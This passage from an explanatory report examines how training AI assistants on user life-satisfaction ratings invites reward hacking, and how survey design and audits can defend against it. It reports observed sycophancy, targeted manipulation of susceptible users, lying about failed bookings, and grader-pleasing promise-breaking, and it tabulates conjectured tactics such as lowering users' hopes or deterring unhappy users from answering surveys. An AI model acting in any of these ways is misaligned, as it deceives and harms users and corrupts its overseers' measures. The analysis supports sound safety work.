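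Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version's transcripts, although its use of "bye" had almost tripled. Counting that word revealed the problem, but a developer has to know which word to count.

Another of their examples is closer to the problem with wellbeing ratings. When a user was unhappy, both the baseline reply and a higher-scoring one offered to listen. The baseline reply then asked what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one left out that question and ended with reassurance and a list of resources. Many people would welcome the reassurance, but someone who had just lost her job might need the question more.

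### Other lessons from user feedback

Another team at Meta decided not to use such signals directly as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict user behaviour, including whether someone would keep chatting or leave a thumbs-up.

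These predictions had several faults. One was "ending bias", which arose because users mostly left a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Users tended to react to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. The predictions also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the quality of the latest reply. Life-satisfaction ratings would probably make this last problem worse, because most of what makes someone satisfied with their life happens outside the chat.

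Nie and colleagues used two of the predictions, whether the user would keep chatting and whether they would give a thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate replies. The model then learned to imitate the top-ranked replies. This optimizes less strongly for the predictions than using them directly as a reward, but replies that exploit errors in the predictions can still rank highly.

The main reward in that project, which came from paid annotators' preferences, also caused problems. One reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. After that, the team treated unusually high scores as a warning. In another test, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied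 the style of earlier messages. Hiding a feature from the reward may therefore not be enough to stop it from spreading.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with changes to memory and newer data. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not measure how much the clicks contributed.

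The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. The users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, because part of the training had rewarded the model for winning that kind of approval. A developer that trained on life-satisfaction ratings would make the same mistake if it took a rise in those ratings as proof that the training had worked.

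In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people tire of flattery, but it would help less if they kept enjoying it.

### Targeting a few users

A habit that annoys most users will lower the average rating, unless the assistant can tell who likes it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would teach a model to tell users apart. The main model they trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was far weaker than today's assistants. Other language models simulated the users and gave the feedback.

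The researchers used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about a system error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
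| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and rarely did most of these things at first. The researchers didn't show it how to manipulate anyone. Random variation in its replies was enough for it to learn the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

In the therapy-style chats, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by descriptions of their character, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it needed only some difference between users that correlated with their feedback.

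The same arithmetic shows why targeting can be easy to learn. Suppose a tactic raises the rating by one rung for only 2% of users. The average effect across all users is then 0.02 rungs, and detecting it would take 160,000 people per group. If the assistant can recognise the susceptible users, 64 of them per group would be enough, and a developer would find about that many in every 3,200 users.

The researchers also tried two ways to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the therapy-style chats, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The other method used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but when it stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings,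 the assistant learned to discourage users from taking the trip instead. Similarly, if a developer filtered out conversations in which the assistant asks for a 10, the assistant might learn to change the subject instead.

The model's written reasoning did little to reveal the problem. When the researchers asked it to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its reply. The same justification would be even more plausible from an assistant trained on wellbeing ratings, since cheering people up often is good for them.

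This experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it. It can't show how many real people would reward manipulation, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training could have reinforced the habits described so far even if the model had no representation of what earned the reward. With such a representation, a model could search for ways to raise its score instead of finding them only by chance.

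Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about a grader affected the behaviour of four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. Some copies saw documents claiming that the automatic grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another, while other copies saw documents with these preferences reversed. If a model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference in both cases, its beliefs about the grader were affecting what it did. On average over 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tests.

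They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. After reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

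Language models have probably been trained on a good deal of survey research. A model that tried to please its grader, and worked out that the grader was a life-satisfaction question, could deliberately try to cheer people up or remind them of good times. It might also behave well whenever it believed its developer was checking for manipulation, just as the late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

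The evidence for this is indirect. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and similar tasks, where graders often leave obvious clues such as automatic tests, and they limit their claims to those tasks. A friendly chat that a user rates weeks later has fewer such clues, so an assistant is more likely to learn these habits through trial and error, though the two ways of learning can work together.

### Ways to raise a life-satisfaction rating

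The table lists the main ways an assistant could raise ratings without improving lives. "Observed" means a model learned the behaviour from real or simulated user feedback, though never from life-satisfaction ratings. "Inferred" means survey experiments suggest the behaviour would change people's ratings, but nobody has shown an assistant learning it. "Conjectured" means there is no direct evidence of either kind, though people whose pay depends on ratings may do something similar.

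| What the assistant does | Evidence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a warmer or more flattering tone | Observed | One reply |
| Avoids awkward questions or bad news | Observed | One reply |
| Turns to a pleasant topic before the survey | Inferred | A few turns; memory helps |
| Reminds the user of good events or worse-off people | Inferred | A few turns; memory helps |
| Lowers the user's hopes over time | Conjectured | Many conversations |
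| Saves its most cheerful chats for survey days | Conjectured | A clue to the survey date |
| Asks for the rating when the user is happy | Conjectured | Control over when the survey appears |
| Gets contented users to answer and puts others off | Conjectured | Control over invitations, or influence over who replies |
| Tells users that a 7 is a poor score | Conjectured | One remark before the survey |

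Behaviours that need only one reply are the easiest to learn. Nie and colleagues trained their chatbot only on its next reply to an existing conversation, so the training couldn't directly reward a tactic that takes effect ten messages later. Williams and colleagues tried rewards spanning up to ten steps and found little extra harm, but their training was unstable at that length. They expected manipulation over longer periods to become more effective as training methods improved.

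Training could lead an assistant to cause some slow changes in users even if each reward covers only one reply. Suppose a user regrets never becoming a musician, and the assistant tells her that hardly anyone manages it. If she feels better and gives that reply a thumbs-up, training will make similar remarks more likely. After a year of them, she may expect less of her life and rate it higher.

Memory matters most for choosing topics, because an assistant without it has to rely on what the user has said in the current conversation. That may be enough for some tactics, since the model in the therapy-style chats needed only a short description of each user. OpenAI reports that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general.

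The assistant may not need to know much to take advantage of timing either. If a developer sends its survey every Sunday evening and the assistant can see the date, training could teach it to be more cheerful on Sundays without it learning that a survey exists. If the assistant displays the survey itself, it could also wait until the user has had good news. Even if the developer chooses both the users and the time, the assistant could still affect who answers. Telling a tired, unhappy user not to worry about any messages tonight might be kind, but it could also keep a rating of 3 out of the average.

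## Do random, delayed and separate surveys remove the incentive?

Random, delayed and separate surveys remove most of the reward for cheering people up just before they rate their lives. An assistant is still rewarded for lasting changes in what people expect from life, and it may still influence who answers. These surveys also leave developers with fewer ratings and a longer wait for each one.

A developer collects an immediate rating during a conversation or just after it. An out-of-band rating comes from outside the conversation, through a channel that the assistant doesn't run, such as an email from a survey company. A developer who wants out-of-band ratings has to choose when and where to ask, who asks, which questions come first and which people to include. Each choice blocks some kinds of influence and leaves others possible.

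### When to ask

Suppose a cheerful chat lifts a user's mood for two hours, raising their life-satisfaction rating by 0.3 of a rung. A survey straight after the chat would always capture this increase. If the survey instead arrives at a random moment in a 30-day window, the chance that it falls in those two hours is 2 in 720, or one in 360. The average reward for the chat then drops from 0.3 to about 0.0008.

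However, training strengthens habits, and a cheerful habit affects every chat. Twenty cheerful chats would affect mood for 40 of the month's 720 hours, or 5.6%, and raise the expected reward by about 0.017. That is still less than the 0.03 from better debt advice in the earlier example, if the advice has helped by the time of the survey. With immediate surveys, the cheerful chat raised the reward ten times as much as the advice did.

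Surveys normally arrive while people are awake, which is about 480 hours a month, so twenty chats would really cover 8.3% of the possible times. The protection is even weaker for heavy users. Someone who has three well-spaced chats a day would spend 6 of their 16 waking hours in a better mood. The habit would then add 0.11 of a rung, again more than the debt advice.

It is safer to schedule surveys without regard to a user's chats, and to record how long ago the last chat ended, than to wait until the user has gone a day without chatting. If surveys waited for a day without chats, each new conversation would postpone the survey, so an assistant could delay unhappy users' surveys by keeping them talking.

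The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) recommends spreading surveys evenly over the days of the week and, ideally, over a whole year, including holidays. Weekends and seasons affect answers, especially answers about feelings. A developer comparing two models should therefore survey both groups of users in the same weeks.

### Changes that outlast the delay

When surveys are randomly timed, the reward for a change depends on how long it lasts. This favours real help, but it also favours lasting changes in how people use the scale. The National Academies give the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10 and then has kidney stones, which hurt far more. Afterwards, they rate the same chronic pain at 5. A survey a month later would also get a 5, because the person now has a different idea of what a 10 feels like.

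Suppose an assistant gradually lowers users' hopes, and this permanently raises their ratings by 0.1. With immediate surveys, the assistant's reward for this would be a third of its reward for one cheerful chat, but with random surveys it would be about six times the reward for twenty cheerful chats. Delaying surveys may therefore make training favour brief flattery less, and both real help and slow changes in people's standards more. Slow changes are harder for an assistant to learn because they take many conversations, but they are also harder for a developer to notice.

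### Hiding the schedule

Psychologists have long experience with surprise surveys, such as the text messages about mood in the Swedish study. They call the method experience sampling. In *The Open Handbook of Experience Sampling Methodology* (2022), Dejonckheere and Erbas describe four kinds of schedule:

| Schedule | When the questions arrive | What an assistant could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At the same times each day | Any clue to the time |
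| Random | At any moments during the day | Very little |
| Semi-random | At one random moment in each of several equal periods | The end of a period in which no survey has come |
| Event-based | After a particular event, such as a panic attack | The event itself |

A rating at the end of each chat is event-based, and the assistant has some influence over when a chat ends. Surveys at fixed times are easier to fit into the day, so more people answer them, but Dejonckheere and Erbas warn that people may change their behaviour as the time approaches. For example, someone might avoid starting an argument with their spouse two minutes before a questionnaire. An assistant could also learn to avoid difficult subjects just before a survey.

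*Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 studies and found that 47% used semi-random schedules, a compromise between fixed and random ones, while 30% used fixed schedules and 15% used fully random ones. *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols* reports a four-week experiment with 395 people in which fixed and varying times produced no difference in the states people reported, so the choice may matter little in ordinary research. But nobody in that experiment stood to gain from predicting the schedule, whereas training could reward an assistant for doing so.

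A semi-random schedule is partly predictable. If every user gets one survey a month, and a user hasn't had one by the 30th, one must be about to arrive. A daily lottery avoids this by giving each user a one in 30 chance of a survey every day. Users still get one a month on average, but no day is more likely than any other. Coverage would be uneven, though, since about 5% of users would go 90 days without a survey.

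Users can also reveal the schedule by telling the assistant that a survey has just arrived. If they have all day to answer, they might chat first and reply in a better mood. *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* (2025) raises the concern that people may choose which moments to report, even when they can't predict the prompts. In the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed, the time limit for starting a questionnaire ranged from 90 seconds to eight hours, with a median of 30 minutes. A short limit leaves less time to chat before answering, but more surveys go unanswered.

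Random timing makes leaks of the survey schedule easier to detect. If the assistant has no information about the schedule, its conversations in the hours before a survey should differ from its other conversations only by chance. A developer could train a separate model to predict whether a survey was coming, using transcripts that end before it arrived. If the predictions were better than chance, the assistant would probably have found some clue to the schedule.

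### Where to ask, and who asks

Moving the survey question out of the chat stops the assistant from wording it, introducing it or choosing a good moment to show it, but what the assistant said in the chat can still affect the answer. An email sent straight after a chat could even increase the effect of the topic just discussed, so a separate survey also needs a delay.

Having an outside organisation run the surveys, as many American hospitals do, offers further protection. Users may feel less need to be kind to an assistant they like if a stranger asks the question. The organisation can also keep the survey schedule secret from the developer's staff, who may want a new model to do well.

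No study cited here compares life ratings given to a chatbot with ratings given to an outside surveyor. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons between survey methods. In a large British survey that the National Academies describe, people rated their life satisfaction about 0.5 points higher by telephone than face to face. The OECD reports that web answers tend to be lower than both, though the differences may be small. A wish to sound cheerful to an interviewer can't fully explain these differences, because telephone and face-to-face surveys both use interviewers.

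Whatever the cause, a half-point difference is larger than most of the effects an assistant is likely to produce. A developer who surveyed one model's users by telephone and another's on the web could mistake the effect of the survey method for a difference between the models, so both groups need the same method and wording.

The survey invitation should not mention the assistant, because thinking about the assistant could lead people to overrate its importance. But users have a right to know that their answers may train it. A developer could explain this fully when people sign up, then send an invitation weeks later that doesn't mention the assistant.

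### What comes first

The OECD recommends asking wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, ideally straight after the eligibility questions. It advises against placing them after questions about income, politics, employment, crime, discrimination or anything that hints at social rank. Questions about age, gender and household composition are safer to ask first. The OECD also recommends a short introduction to separate the wellbeing questions from other subjects, and asking general questions before specific ones, such as life satisfaction before satisfaction with a job or a relationship.

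This order prevents the survey from bringing up a topic that raises or lowers the rating, but a topic the assistant brought up an hour earlier can still affect it. Giving one's age takes a few seconds and probably doesn't distract anyone from thinking about a conversation they had about their divorce.

A transition question, such as the one Gallup added after its political questions, might help more. But the National Academies cite research by Schwarz and Schuman showing that such a question can create its own context effect if it is related to the wellbeing question that follows. The simplest solution is to ask everyone the same questions in the same order, so that any effect that is the same for both models' users cancels out when the developer compares the models.

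### Who is sampled

Someone other than the assistant should draw a random sample from a list of users. This prevents the assistant from inviting only people who have just had good news.

Who is on the survey list matters as much as choosing from it at random, so the list should include everyone who started with a given model, even if they have since stopped using it. Suppose a new model irritates unhappy people, and the 10% of users who leave rate their lives at 4 on average, while the 90% who stay average 6.5. The true average is 6.25, but a survey of current users would give 6.5. The model would appear to have raised life satisfaction by a quarter of a rung when it had only driven away people who were struggling.

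### Training on hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings given after people knew the outcome would train a better chatbot. They argue that someone who rates advice straight away is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out. A customer who has just chosen a television doesn't yet know whether it has the features they need, so a chatbot can get a better rating by exaggerating.

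They compare two values. The first formula describes an immediate rating and the second a rating given in hindsight:

foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the user expects

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes that follow, or that a separate simulation predicts

The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user expects, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does, such as which television they buy. The simulation can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to exaggerate, as long as it doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine what happened.

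Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the user needs to see. Suppose that each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1, and that R is the difference between the best and worst possible benefit at any one step. Stopping after N steps changes a comparison between two chatbots by at most:

error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the largest possible difference over all time is 10. Stopping after 10 steps could leave an error of 3.1, but stopping after 50 would leave less than 0.05.

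They tested the idea on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the chatbot knew the details of three options and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought something that lacked a required feature scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings used in training.

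In the shopping task, one model trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the customers' score was 0.18. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered the real benefit in restaurant and course advice.

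Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return their purchase. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
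|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The later ratings differed because people had learned a fact, not because time had passed, since the whole study typically took under five minutes. A delayed life-satisfaction survey lets a good mood fade, but people won't necessarily have learned by then whether the assistant's advice was good.

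A shop can check whether a television has a feature, but no simulation can reliably show someone how their life would have gone with different advice. Their reaction to an imagined life would also be a prediction, so the focusing illusion could distort it. A developer therefore has to wait for the person to live through the consequences, and by then a family illness or a new job may have affected the rating more than anything the assistant said.

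The formal argument also assumes that people's preferences are fixed. If an assistant lowers someone's hopes, they will judge the outcome by a lower standard, so even a perfectly timed rating could reward the assistant for doing this.

Hindsight can also miss what an assistant leaves out, as one failure that Liang and colleagues report suggests. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although it had information on a suitable one for $770. The customer bought it and would later have confirmed that it had the right racks. In the same way, a user whose assistant never mentioned a training course can't regret missing it.

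### Comparing immediate and delayed gains

A developer can measure how much of a new model's benefit lasts by randomly assigning users to the old or new model, and randomly assigning half of each group to an immediate or a delayed survey. Each person answers only once, so that an earlier answer can't affect a later one. All four groups should get the same question through the same outside channel. These are invented results on the Cantril ladder:

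| Survey | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 6.60 | 6.90 | 0.30 |
| Delayed | 6.50 | 6.54 | 0.04 |

Right after a chat, the new model's users gave ratings 0.30 higher than the old model's users did, but the difference was only 0.04 later, so 0.26 of the gain was short-lived. The developer needs the old model's users for comparison because people may give higher ratings after any chat. Without them, the developer would see the new model's ratings fall from 6.90 to 6.54 and attribute the whole drop of 0.36 to the new model, although a drop of 0.10 also occurred with the old one.

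The 0.26 may reflect manipulation or a real benefit that faded. A chat that comforted someone through a bad evening could produce the same numbers as one that steered them towards happy memories because a survey was coming. The developer would have to read the conversations and people's reports of their feelings to tell which happened. Either way, immediate ratings would have exaggerated the lasting benefit more than sevenfold.

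If a model lowered immediate ratings but raised delayed ones, it might be having difficult conversations that helped users later. If it raised both equally, its effect lasted, but this could be because users' lives improved or because they came to expect less.

The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents for wellbeing surveys, and ideally 5,000 or more. With 5,000 in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 2 rungs, the margin of error would be about 0.08 for each gain and 0.11 for the difference between them. A sample of that size is enough to show that most of the gain was short-lived. But the delayed gain of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 40,000 people in each delayed group.

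The ratings from this audit should never enter training. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to do well on the audit, and the developer would lose an independent check.

### Missing answers

Many people won't reply. In the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed, participants typically answered about 77% of prompts, and most studies paid them. An unpaid survey of ordinary users would probably have a much lower response rate.

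Missing answers do little harm if they are unrelated to how people feel. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) studied more than 25,000 prompts sent to 592 people in Germany and could partly predict who would answer and when. People's past record of answering was the most useful predictor, followed by where they were, such as at home or work. A developer can correct for differences like these by giving more weight to answers from people who resemble those who didn't reply.

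This correction fails if people skip the survey because of the feeling it would have measured. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, a small pilot study with Black men, one participant described swiping notifications away almost by reflex when he was in a bad mood. Another skipped the last day because it was the anniversary of a loved one's death. Two accounts can't show how common this is, but answers missing for these reasons would matter most.

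An assistant could add to the problem even if surveys were sent at random times. If its habit of telling tired, unhappy people to ignore their messages made them less likely to answer the survey, the average rating would rise, as it did for the garage that surveyed fewer of its dissatisfied customers.

Comparing response rates between models would reveal some cases, but an assistant could also encourage contented users to reply and so keep the overall rate unchanged. A better check is to offer a random group of users a much larger payment, so that nearly all of them answer. If their average rating is lower than the ordinary survey's, unhappy people are probably missing from the ordinary survey. The developer can then see whether the gap is wider for the new model.

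### Fewer ratings and less privacy

A user who has twenty chats a month could give twenty immediate ratings, but would give at most one or two in a monthly lottery. A company with a million users and a 25% response rate would still get about 250,000 ratings a month, but a small company might not get enough to detect any benefit. Developers also have to wait for the answers before each round of training. They may be tempted to avoid this wait by using a model that predicts delayed ratings from transcripts, but this would again give the assistant an immediate score to exploit.

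Delayed surveys also require someone to keep a link between a person's conversations and their later answers. The OECD stresses confidentiality because some wellbeing questions are sensitive, and a transcript about a failing marriage is even more sensitive. For an audit, the survey company can send the developer only the average rating for each model. But for training, the developer has to know which conversations came before each rating. The company could replace names with random codes and delete the link after training, but people can often be recognised from what they say in a chat.

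The questions can also burden people. Some participants in the pilot study said repeated questions about suicide made them feel worse when they were already low. A monthly question about life satisfaction is much milder, but users should be able to stop the surveys without losing access to the assistant.

### A workable protocol

A developer could combine these choices as follows:

1. Explain the surveys when users sign up, and ask permission to use their answers for evaluation and training separately.
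2. Assign users to models at random, and keep everyone on the survey list even if they stop using the assistant.
3. Give each person a one in 30 chance of a survey every day, at a random waking hour, with about an hour to reply.
4. Have an outside organisation send a neutral invitation, ask for age and household composition, and then ask about life satisfaction before anything else.
5. Keep the schedule and the answers out of the assistant's memory, and test its transcripts for signs that it can predict a survey.
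6. Pay a random group enough to get nearly complete answers, and compare them with everyone else.
7. Run the immediate-against-delayed audit on every new model before a wide release, and use delayed ratings as a reward only after the measures have held up in evaluation.

Surveying users at random times should make a single burst of cheerfulness nearly useless for raising the reward. It works less well for people who talk to the assistant for much of the day, since almost any random moment will come soon after a chat. An hour is also long enough for a user to mention the survey and get a comforting reply before answering.

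The greatest weakness of these surveys is that the same person supplies every rating. If an assistant has changed what someone hopes for or whom they compare themselves with, that person will judge their life by the new standard whenever the survey arrives and whoever sends it.

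## Can other people's reports and behaviour check the ratings?

Reports from other people and records of behaviour can expose a large false rise in ratings, but they are too imprecise to detect a small one. They can also be wrong in the same direction as the ratings, because someone who has come to see their life differently will also talk and act differently.

A second measure is a useful check if it tracks the same wellbeing and the assistant can't change it by the same means. Another life-satisfaction question in the same survey tracks the same wellbeing, but a good mood would raise both answers. The assistant can't change local rainfall, but rainfall doesn't track wellbeing. Friends' ratings and sleep records partly meet both conditions.

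### How well friends and relatives know

An informant report is a rating of someone's wellbeing by a person who knows them well. Across 44 samples totalling 8,897 people, self-ratings and informant reports of wellbeing correlated at 0.42 on average. In a later survey, nearly 21,000 Estonians invited a partner, relative or friend to rate them, and the correlation for life satisfaction was 0.48.

Much of the disagreement behind these correlations comes from errors in both self-ratings and informants' reports. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, had 335 Toronto students and both their parents rate themselves and each other. A self-rating of life satisfaction and a report from one relative were about equally accurate, each correlating at about 0.6 with what the raters' answers had in common. Two ratings of that quality would correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 =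 0.36, so a low correlation between them doesn't mean that informants are poor judges.

Zou and colleagues estimated what several wellbeing measures had in common. The average of three informants' ratings correlated at 0.77 with this estimate, compared with 0.62 for the students' self-ratings. But the method counts whatever the raters agree on as accurate, including shared mistakes. Mothers and fathers agreed with each other more than with the students, probably because parents share some biases. If someone told the whole family that everything was fine, the method would count their agreement as accuracy.

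Informants also can't observe feelings directly, and their ratings match self-ratings less closely for feelings than for life satisfaction. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, people's ratings of their own loneliness correlated with their partners' ratings of them at 0.42 to 0.55 on most scales, but at only 0.22 when both answered a single direct question. Some partners may not have noticed the loneliness, or may not have wanted to report it.

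### Noticing a change

To check an assistant's effect, informants have to notice that someone's life has changed, which may be harder than knowing whether that person is generally happy. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed college students and people who knew them. Students' and informants' reports agreed well at the start, but the two groups' reports of change did not correlate significantly on any of 17 measures.

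A three-month trial of PEACH, a coaching app with a chatbot, had better results. People chose a personality trait to change, and their friends, relatives or partners rated them before and after. Among people who wanted more of a trait, such as being outgoing, self-ratings rose by 0.52 standard deviations and observers' ratings by 0.35. Among people who wanted less of a trait, self-ratings fell by 0.58, but observers' ratings fell by only 0.22, not a statistically significant change. Most of this group wanted to become less emotionally vulnerable. Others can't easily see such an inner change, according to a University of Zurich press release on idw, a German science news service.

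Even the better result is fragile. When Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) analysed the three most popular goals separately in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, observers generally reported small, non-significant changes. An assistant could therefore help someone worry less without their friends noticing.

The opposite error is also possible, because informants learn much of what they know from the user. If an assistant persuades a man that his disappointing life is about as good as anyone's, he will probably tell his daughter so. Zou and colleagues asked informants to respond to statements such as "In most ways my father thinks that his life is close to his ideal". If the daughter responds accurately, her rating will rise with his. Her answers to questions about things she has seen herself, such as whether he still meets his friends, would depend less on what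 he says.

Informants should be more useful for detecting brief effects. The effect of a cheerful chat on the day of a survey will usually have worn off before a friend next sees the user. But the friend may use the same assistant, which could then influence both ratings. A developer should therefore analyse ratings from informants who don't use it separately.

### An alarm for suspicious gains

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new model. Some weeks later, the new model's users rate their lives 0.3 standard deviations higher, but informants rate the two groups the same. Self-ratings and informant reports correlate at 0.4. Whether the developer should worry depends on how much a real gain would have raised the informants' ratings.

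The obvious prediction is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations. This is how much higher informants typically rate one person than another whose self-rating is 0.3 lower. But part of an ordinary difference between two people's self-ratings is noise, or reflects how generously each person uses the scale, and informants don't share those errors. A real improvement in many users' lives is a different case. If both kinds of rating are equally accurate, each correlates with wellbeing at √0.4, or about 0.63. A real gain of 0.47 standard deviations in wellbeing would then raise both ratings equally:

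rise in each rating = 0.63 × 0.47 ≈ 0.3

This assumes that informants notice a recent change as readily as a long-standing difference. The studies of personality change cast doubt on this. In the more successful half of the PEACH trial, observers reported about two thirds as much change as people reported in themselves. The same ratio here would give a rise of 0.2.

The earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes gives the number of informants needed to detect each rise:

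| Assumption about informants | Expected rise (SD) | Informants per group |
|---|---|---|
| They notice the whole gain | 0.30 | 178 |
| They notice two thirds of it, as in PEACH | 0.20 | 400 |
| Their ratings follow the ordinary correlation of 0.4 | 0.12 | 1,111 |

With 1,111 informants per group, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 0.08 standard deviations, so finding no difference would count against all three predictions. With 178 per group, the margin would be about 0.21, and finding no difference would count against only the largest prediction.

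These figures assume one informant per user. Asking three informants about each user would reduce the number of users needed per group in the top row from 178 to about 115, but would increase the number of informants from 178 to 345. Asking one informant about each of many users is therefore more efficient for comparing models, though several informants are more useful for judging how one person is doing.

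Finding enough informants could be difficult. Chrystal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning*, collected both kinds of report in a 16-week exercise trial with 273 older adults. Only 117 informants answered at the start and 84 at the end. They had known the participants for 33 years on average, and informants and participants gave identical average life-satisfaction ratings at the start. If 43% of users supplied an informant, as at the start of that trial, a developer would need about 2,600 users per group to get 1,111 informants, and users of an ordinary app might be less willing to supply one.

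The developer should investigate a flat result, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The benefit might be internal, or friends might not have seen the user lately. The developer could ask the informants again a few months later and read a sample of the conversations in the meantime.

The alarm also works only for large gains. On a ladder with a standard deviation of 2 rungs, 0.3 standard deviations is 0.6 of a rung, as large as the effect of Gallup's political questions. To check a gain of 0.04 of a rung, a developer would need 40,000 informants per group even if the informants noticed the whole gain, and 250,000 if their ratings rose only as much as their usual correlation with self-ratings predicts.

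### Leaving jobs, homes and partners

People's behaviour can also show whether their ratings mean anything. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that had followed people in the UK, Germany and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the next.

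In all three countries, less satisfied people were more likely to leave, or to go into hospital. The pattern held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person with themselves in other years and adjusted for changes in things like income and family size. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

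In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted what happened better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, education and marital status. The margins were often tiny. For separations in Germany, the model with the rating explained 15.4% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the model with the other facts. Both models also included each person's age and usual likelihood of leaving, so the rating alone explained less than 15.4%.

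This is good evidence that ratings are informative when nobody is trying to raise them. But these were ratings of parts of life, so they don't show how much a rise in overall life satisfaction should change what people do.

When an assistant manipulates a rating, the person's behaviour can also change to match it. The woman in the earlier example rated her life higher after her assistant kept mentioning worse relationships, and she stopped planning to leave her controlling partner. A developer who took fewer separations as confirmation that users' lives had improved would be wrong. Leaving can also be a success, as when Ana found work with better hours. Even an action that takes up people's time, such as the goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, can have several explanations.

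### Sleep, movement and heart rate

Phones and wearable devices can record sleep, activity and some social contact without asking anyone for a rating. A pleasant chat before a survey can't change how someone slept last week. If ratings rose while users slept less and saw fewer people, the developer would have good reason to suspect that users were spending too much time with the assistant.

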